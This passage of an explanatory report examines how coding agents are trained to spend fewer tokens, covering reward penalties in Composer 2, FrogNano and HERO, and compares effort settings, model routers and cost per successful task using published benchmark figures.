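The curve has this effect only because Cursor follows Dr. GRPO in not dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as ordinary GRPO does. Suppose all attempts at two tasks succeed. On the easy task, half use 3 units and half use 8, while on the hard task, half use 99 and half use 104. If the penalty counts in full, the shorter attempts get an advantage of 1 on the easy task and 0.25 on the hard one. Dividing by the standard deviation would make both advantages 1.

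The curve matches impatience better than it matches the cost of computing. Each extra unit adds less to the penalty, but computing doesn't get cheaper as a run goes on, and later turns usually involve more rereading than earlier ones. With the settings above, an agent that always uses 99 units gets a penalty of 18. One that uses 3 units half the time and 195 the other half also averages 99 units, but its average penalty is 14. A developer could therefore see the average penalty fall without saving any computation.

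### What Composer 2's results show

Cursor reports that penalties of this kind help the model learn efficient behaviour, such as making several tool calls in parallel. A weight on turns would encourage parallel calls. Suppose each tool call adds 0.25 to x and each turn adds 2. Ignoring tokens, an agent that reads four files in four turns has an x of 9, while one that requests all four files at once has an x of 3. With the same invented settings, the penalty drops from 4.3 to 2. If turns had no weight, x would be 1 in both cases, and combining the calls would not reduce the penalty.

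Lamb and colleagues saw similar behaviour in agents trained with turn budgets. But Cursor doesn't report how often Composer 2 makes parallel calls, or any results for a version trained without the penalty. Some of the behaviour may also come from the model Cursor started with. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents that model and a system that splits a task into parts and works on them at the same time.

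Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineering sessions. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%, and Composer 1.5, the previous version, scored 44.2%. Two of the strongest models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 58.2% and 63.9%.

Cursor says that Composer 2 uses about as many tokens as other models, and that its median cost per task is similar to that of smaller models or larger ones on low-effort settings. The cost advantage therefore seems to come more from cheaper tokens than from fewer tokens. Composer 2 uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, and Cursor cites such differences to explain why token counts don't fully capture efficiency. Cursor's headline comparison also sets Composer 2's serving cost against other companies' prices, which normally include a profit margin. The median is also insensitive to the most expensive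 tasks, where the penalty's rate is lowest.

None of these comparisons isolates the penalty's effect, because Cursor also trained Kimi K2.5 further on code, used reinforcement learning to improve its solutions, and taught it to summarise its own work, which saved tokens independently of the penalty. Cursor also rewarded coding style and communication, and sometimes added more rewards when the model picked up unwanted habits, such as leaving long reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. Cursor doesn't say what caused either habit.

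### Penalising only successful runs

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, published token counts from before and after they introduced a penalty. They trained a coding agent with 4 billion parameters at Microsoft Research. A completed, successful run earned

reward = 1 if n ≤ N, and 1 − α ln(n / N) if n > N

where n is the number of tokens the agent wrote, N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. Past the allowance, each doubling costs the same amount, about 0.07 if α is 0.1. Failed runs earned zero whatever their length, so the agent couldn't gain by failing quickly. This curve resembles Cursor's with q close to 1, but n leaves out tool output and turns.

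Training had five rounds, each with about 300 new synthetic tasks. Kim and colleagues added the penalty in the third round because reasoning had been getting longer and making training more expensive. The table shows how each version did on SWE-bench Verified.

| Version | Penalty in training | Issues solved | Tokens written | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 39.4% | 11,000 | 37.8 |
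| Round 1 | No | 48.2% | 12,000 | 20.1 |
| Round 2 | No | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 |
| Round 3 | Yes | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 |
| Round 4 | Yes | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 |
| Round 5 | Yes | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 |

In round 3, the agent wrote 19% fewer tokens and solved more issues. The training tasks had also changed, so the penalty may not explain the whole reduction. Kim and colleagues also compared training with and without the penalty and found that it limited the growth in written tokens. They saw no noticeable loss of performance but give no success rates for that comparison.

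The reduction was gone by round 5, when the agent wrote more than it had before the penalty and took twice as many steps as in round 2. Some growth was likely because round 5 had harder tasks and allowed twice as many turns in training.

Parallel tool calls nearly disappeared after round 2, falling to 0.46% in round 4. Kim and colleagues treat this as a forgotten skill and don't attribute it to the penalty, though a penalty on written tokens gives an agent little reason to combine calls. When they fine-tuned the final agent on runs with parallel calls, the rate of such calls rose from 1.7% to 17.7% and the average number of steps fell from 53.5 to 36.6 in their main evaluation. The agent's success rate was 61.5% before this fine-tuning and 59.6% after.

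FrogNano's training does divide by the standard deviation, but it discards any task on which all attempts succeed or all fail. This prevents small differences in length from dominating training. However, tasks the agent always solves then don't train it to be brief, although those are the tasks on which Cursor most wants to save effort.

### Targeting unproductive turns

Li and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for Composer 2 by training the same Qwen3.5 models on the same 640 tasks, once with ordinary GRPO and once with their own method, HERO, which takes token use into account. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, with average tokens per issue in brackets.

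| Model | Before training | GRPO, success only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 32.8% (4.5 million) | 37.4% (6.8 million) | 40.0% (4.5 million) |
| 9 billion | 45.0% (4.5 million) | 47.0% (5.9 million) | 49.2% (3.5 million) |
| 35 billion | 57.2% (2.9 million) | 59.2% (5.2 million) | 60.6% (2.7 million) |

Rewarding success alone raised token use by 31% to 79%. HERO used 34% to 48% fewer tokens than GRPO and solved slightly more issues. The same pattern held on a second benchmark, which covers nine programming languages. Any one of the gains in success could be due to chance, but HERO had the higher success rate in all six comparisons.

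HERO adjusts ordinary GRPO in four ways:

1. It compares each attempt's total tokens, including input, with the median for attempts at the same task that had the same outcome. An attempt at or below the median gets a full efficiency score, and one at twice the median gets about a quarter of it.
2. It penalises the 20% of turns in which the model was most certain of each next token. Those turns were more likely to repeat a tool call, continue a long stretch of searching or produce a tool error.
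3. It ignores efficiency until more than 60% of attempts at a task succeed, then phases it in. For the largest model the threshold is 80%.
4. It stops the efficiency terms from making a successful attempt's advantage negative or a failed attempt's positive.

The last two are essential. Without them, the smallest model's token use fell to 2.1 million, but it solved only 29.2% of issues, fewer than before training.

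Comparing whole attempts saved more tokens than penalising individual turns. Without the turn penalty, the smallest model solved 37.8% of issues with 4.9 million tokens. With the turn penalty but without the comparison of whole attempts, it solved 39.0% with 6.0 million. Penalising the wrong turns was worse than penalising none. When the researchers penalised a random 20% of turns, the model solved 36.8% of issues with 5.4 million tokens.

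A simpler penalty on turns worked for a narrower task. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find the files relevant to a software issue. Each turn after the second reduced the reward by 1%, up to 8%. On one benchmark, the model's F1 score, which falls when it misses relevant files or picks irrelevant ones, was 67.3 both with and without the penalty. On the other, it was 53.4 with the penalty and 54.0 without. The penalised model averaged 3.7 turns. Lasbordes and colleagues say the penalty made runs much shorter, but they don't give the average number of turns without it.

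### Who sets the weights

The weights in Cursor's penalty determine how many thinking tokens are worth one saved turn, and the penalty's size relative to the rest of the reward determines how much success is worth giving up to save effort. Cursor chose these values and hasn't published them. They reflect how it weighs users' time and money and its own serving costs. Its stated reasons for the penalty are the time and resources a response takes and how users feel about extra effort. Cursor's report doesn't discuss how users pay.

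Billing can separate a developer's interests from its users'. Suppose an extra 200,000 tokens would make an agent six percentage points more likely to finish a task worth $5 to the user, an improvement worth 30 cents. Serving the tokens costs the developer 20 cents, but a user who pays by the token pays 60 cents for them.

| Billing | User's net gain | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| By the token | −30 cents | +40 cents |
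| Fixed subscription | +30 cents | −20 cents |

The tokens are worth 10 cents more than they cost to serve, yet one side loses under either arrangement. A developer that bills by the token has a short-term reason to penalise effort too lightly, while one that charges a fixed subscription has a reason to penalise it too heavily. The risk of losing customers limits both incentives. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that it chose its weights to raise revenue, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the weights.

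Even a developer that wants to minimise the bill can set the wrong weights. Li and colleagues tested a method that removes and summarises old context while an agent works. It cut the smallest model's token use by 29% but raised the estimated cost by 30%, because the model could reuse less of its cached input. HERO's own reward counts every token equally, although Li and colleagues' cost estimate gives an output token 40 times the weight of a cached one.

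Some academic teams publish more of their settings, and Lasbordes and colleagues publish all of theirs. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, penalise a coding agent for tool errors and for responses longer than 2,048 tokens. Each penalty can reach 0.5, but together they can subtract no more than 0.25 in a turn. Ruan and colleagues report success rates during training but not token counts, so the effect on cost is unknown. An agent might avoid the length penalty by splitting a long response across two turns, which would increase rereading.

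Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights and a 47-page technical report in July 2026. But Xu notes that the company did not release all of the training data, reward models and training pipeline. Outside developers can run K3 and count the tokens it uses, but they can't inspect its complete reward to see how token use affects it.

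## Leaving cost to effort settings and model routing

Cursor's penalty applies one trade-off between quality and effort to everyone who uses Composer 2. A developer could instead train on ratings of quality alone and let users or software decide how much computing to use for each request.

### The case for cost-blind ratings

Prices change faster than developers can collect new ratings. Suppose a coding agent rereads 4 million cached tokens and writes 40,000. At the prices listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the run costs $6. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in September that cached input cost 75% less with Fable 5.1, which lowers the total to $3. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it is $2.40. A rater who rejected the run at $6 might have accepted it at $2.40, but the stored label would still mark it as rejected.

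The price of an answer can vary even within a day. Anthropic, for example, charges half as much for Fable 5 requests that can wait for batch processing. People also value time and money differently. Someone running a job overnight won't mind a delay that would annoy someone in a meeting. So a rater who factors cost into a label has to guess what a few cents or minutes are worth to somebody else.

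A quality label can be combined later with each user's own λ, described earlier as the amount of quality they would give up to save one unit of cost. The user, or software acting for the user, subtracts λ times the cost from each option's estimated quality and picks the option with the highest result.

A correct price doesn't remove length bias from the preference labels, so the labels still have to be free of it. Users also need cheaper options, which a policy trained only for quality may not offer.

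### Controls on a single model

OpenAI gives developers three controls, all covered in its help page on response length. Its guide to reasoning models has more detail on two of them, effort and the output cap.

| Control | What it changes | Can it cut an answer off? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output tokens | The point at which generation stops | Yes |
| Verbosity (low, medium or high) | How detailed the visible answer is | No |
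| Reasoning effort (up to seven levels, from none to max) | How much the model reasons | No |

The token cap counts hidden reasoning as well as visible text. A model can reach it before starting the answer, and the developer still pays for the reasoning. In OpenAI's sample code, a request for a short script has a cap of 300 tokens, and the code includes a message for when the model reaches the cap before answering. The company recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, so the cap is better for preventing runaway bills than for getting short answers.

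Verbosity has little effect on the bill when most tokens are hidden reasoning. If an answer has 5,000 reasoning tokens and 500 visible ones, halving the visible text saves under 5%. The effort setting controls the reasoning tokens, but not every model accepts every effort level. For example, users can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work.

Claude models have five effort levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects reasoning, tool calls and visible text, but on Fable 5.2 it barely changes the length of replies, so Anthropic advises developers to request the length they want in the prompt. A separate hard limit caps the combined length of the reasoning and reply.

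Asking for brevity can lower quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Anthropic removed it after four days, when one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

Published results suggest that the highest effort levels add little for what they cost. Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, on Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels. The score rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at max, while output rose from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens. Moving from xhigh, the second-highest level, to max added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

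Effort made a much bigger difference to Claude Opus 5 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. The Decoder reports scores of 1,223 at low effort, 1,470 at medium and 1,861 at max. If these follow the usual chess-style scale, the model at max effort would beat itself at medium about 90% of the time. To choose a sensible level, a user needs to know which of these tests is closer to their own work.

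### How a router chooses a model

A router reads a prompt and decides which model should answer it. *RouteLLM* (2024) chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), RouteLLM was trained on 80,000 Chatbot Arena battles and 120,000 synthetic examples to predict how likely the strong model is to beat the weak one on a given prompt. If that probability is above a threshold, the router sends the prompt to the strong model. The operator can raise the threshold to save money.

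Suppose a router is choosing between Fable 5.2, at $40 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $10. If both write 1,000 tokens, Fable costs 4 cents and Sonnet 1 cent, not counting the prompt. The router predicts that Fable would win 52% of votes on a request for a recipe and 80% on a request to fix a bug. On the Bradley-Terry scale, those are quality gaps of 0.08 and 1.39.

A user who would give up 0.2 of quality to save a cent would pay the extra 3 cents for Fable only if it improved quality by at least 0.6. The recipe therefore goes to Sonnet and the bug to Fable. With 80 prompts like the recipe and 20 like the bug, this routing costs $1.60, compared with $4 for using Fable every time. Voters would prefer the all-Fable service only about 51.6% of the time, counting prompts that both services send to Fable as ties.

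A user who would accept a gap of 0.5 for each cent saved should use Sonnet for both. If Fable still cost $50 per million tokens, as version 5.1 did, instead of $40, the first user would need a gap of 0.8 to choose it. A prompt on which Fable would win 67% of votes, a gap of 0.71, would then go to Sonnet instead of Fable. No new ratings are needed when the user's trade-off or the price changes.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, extended this to many models. They trained language models on up to 1.5 million arena votes to predict a Bradley-Terry strength for each of 130 models from a prompt. The voters hadn't seen prices. Frick and colleagues added cost afterwards, by choosing the mix of models that gives the highest expected win rate while keeping the average cost within a budget.

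In January 2025, four such routers competed in the arena with no cost limit. The best scored 1,389, and the best single model available to it scored 1,364. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. Picking the best of four routers probably overstates the lead slightly, but all four beat the single model. In a later test, one router chose among seven models with budgets from about 0.2 to 1.2 cents per answer, and it scored higher than individual models of similar average cost.

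Frick and colleagues estimated cost crudely, multiplying each model's output price by its average response length, so a request for a proof and a greeting sent to the same model had the same assumed cost. Unlike Arena's style control, their basic formula also doesn't adjust for length or formatting, so a model that won votes by writing more would get more of the traffic.

Savings from routing vary widely with the task. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) compares RouteLLM's results across benchmarks. The router cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on MT-Bench while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. On school mathematics, it cut costs by a factor of only 1.49 and kept 87% of GPT-4's score.

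A budget can also lead to waste. In the example above, a router with a budget of 4 cents per answer would use Fable for every recipe, because a 52% chance of winning is better than 48% and the router gets no credit for saving money. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) found a worse problem in existing routers. As budgets loosened, they increasingly picked the most expensive model even where a cheaper one did equally well. The paper's router learns to pick the cheaper model when two do equally well.

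Other projects let the operator choose the balance between performance and cost. The router in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) takes this balance as an input, so operators can change it without retraining, but the router doesn't account for waiting time. *RouteJudge* (2026) compares routers by plotting users' preferences against the actual cost of the models they chose. *RouterArena* (2025) tested 12 routers and found that none was best on both accuracy and cost.

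### Cost per successful task

For work that a test can check, a developer can compare settings without any ratings. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, use this measure:

cost per successful task = average cost of an attempt / share of attempts that succeed

An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs $2 per success.

Their main benchmark, published in August 2026, has 4,644 runs on 24 small coding tasks. They varied the wording of the request, the model and the harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Hidden tests determined whether each run succeeded. Asking the model for several approaches before it chose one multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4 on six open-weight models. The success rate was 96.5% with the ordinary request and 95.2% with the request for several approaches.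 The harness mattered even more. Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as a simpler harness called Pi, with similar success rates.

In a separate test of effort settings, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 solved all eight small tasks at low effort, though the tasks were designed to be tricky. Maximum effort raised the cost per success by 1.5 to 2.8 times and resulted in one fewer success.

Results were less uniform on harder tasks. Weinberger and Hozez chose 25 issues from SWE-bench Verified that needed changes to at least two files and 40 lines, and ran both models on them in Claude Code. The last column of the table is the number of solved issues multiplied by the cost of each.

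| Model and effort | Issues solved | Cost per solved issue | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, low | 17 of 25 | $0.75 | $13 |
| Opus 5, high | 18 | $1.89 | $34 |
| Opus 5, xhigh | 16 | $3.62 | $58 |
| Sonnet 5, low | 12 | $1.76 | $21 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 19 | $2.32 | $44 |
| Sonnet 5, xhigh | 17 | $3.00 | $51 |

For Opus, more effort raised the cost without a clear improvement in results. An earlier run at low effort had solved 16 issues, so differences of one or two are no larger than the variation between runs. Sonnet at high effort solved seven issues that it had failed at low effort and lost none, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But the study's primary comparison, between low and xhigh, was inconclusive, and only three of the six issues gained at xhigh were gained again in a second run.

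Cost per success is a poor guide for choosing an effort level. It is lowest for Sonnet at low effort, where the model fails on more than half the issues. High effort costs $23 more in total and solves seven more issues, or about $3.30 per additional issue. If a fix is worth more than that, high effort is worth the money even though it raises the cost per success. The measure also leaves out the cost of fixing a bug by hand if someone has to do so after the model fails.

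The choice of model mattered at least as much as the effort level. At low effort, Opus solved five more issues than Sonnet and cost $8 less in total. A user who could only adjust Sonnet's effort level would have missed the cheapest good option in the table.

### Unresponsive models and unchanged defaults

An effort setting works only if the model responds to it. Weinberger and Hozez found that the setting had no reliable effect on seven open-weight models accessed through an outside provider. The amount of output stayed the same or fell as effort rose. The provider's software may be the cause, but a model also has to learn what the effort levels mean, and training it to follow a stated budget is one way to teach this.

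A model can respond to its effort setting and still use more tokens than it needs at every level. Fable 5.1 at low effort used 13.1 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 12 million at medium. Token use at a given level also changes between versions. At max effort, Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, and customers who kept that setting paid 20% more per task even though cached input was cheaper. These figures don't show whether training that ignores cost caused the increase.

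Many people never change the effort setting, so whoever picks the default decides how much computing most requests use. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium on 4 March 2026, because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most users stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

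Most users may have kept the default because they were satisfied, hadn't noticed or didn't know which level they needed. The complaints are also hard to interpret, because a bug introduced on 26 March was making Claude forgetful. Fortune (2026) reported in April that subscribers couldn't change the default in the Pro versions of the Claude desktop app and Cowork, another Anthropic agent. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic made the control available on all plans.

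Subscribers who can change the effort level still don't see what an answer costs. Developers who pay by the token can look up the number of reasoning tokens after each OpenAI call, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* charts performance by effort level. In the Claude app, Anthropic tells users that at higher effort, answers take longer and users reach their usage limits sooner. A subscriber who rarely reaches the limit has no financial reason to choose a lower level.

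A poor default can waste most of the money spent on a task. Weinberger and Hozez ran Sonnet 5 on five tasks in DeepSeek Harness, using a configuration that requests heavy reasoning every time. Software that adjusted effort to the task cut the average cost per run from 28 cents to 7, and every run succeeded with or without it. The same software's effort control saved only about 19% in Claude Code, which had a different default.

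Anthropic sets the default effort level to medium for Opus 5.5, whereas Opus 5 defaults to high. A developer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level therefore gets a lower one.
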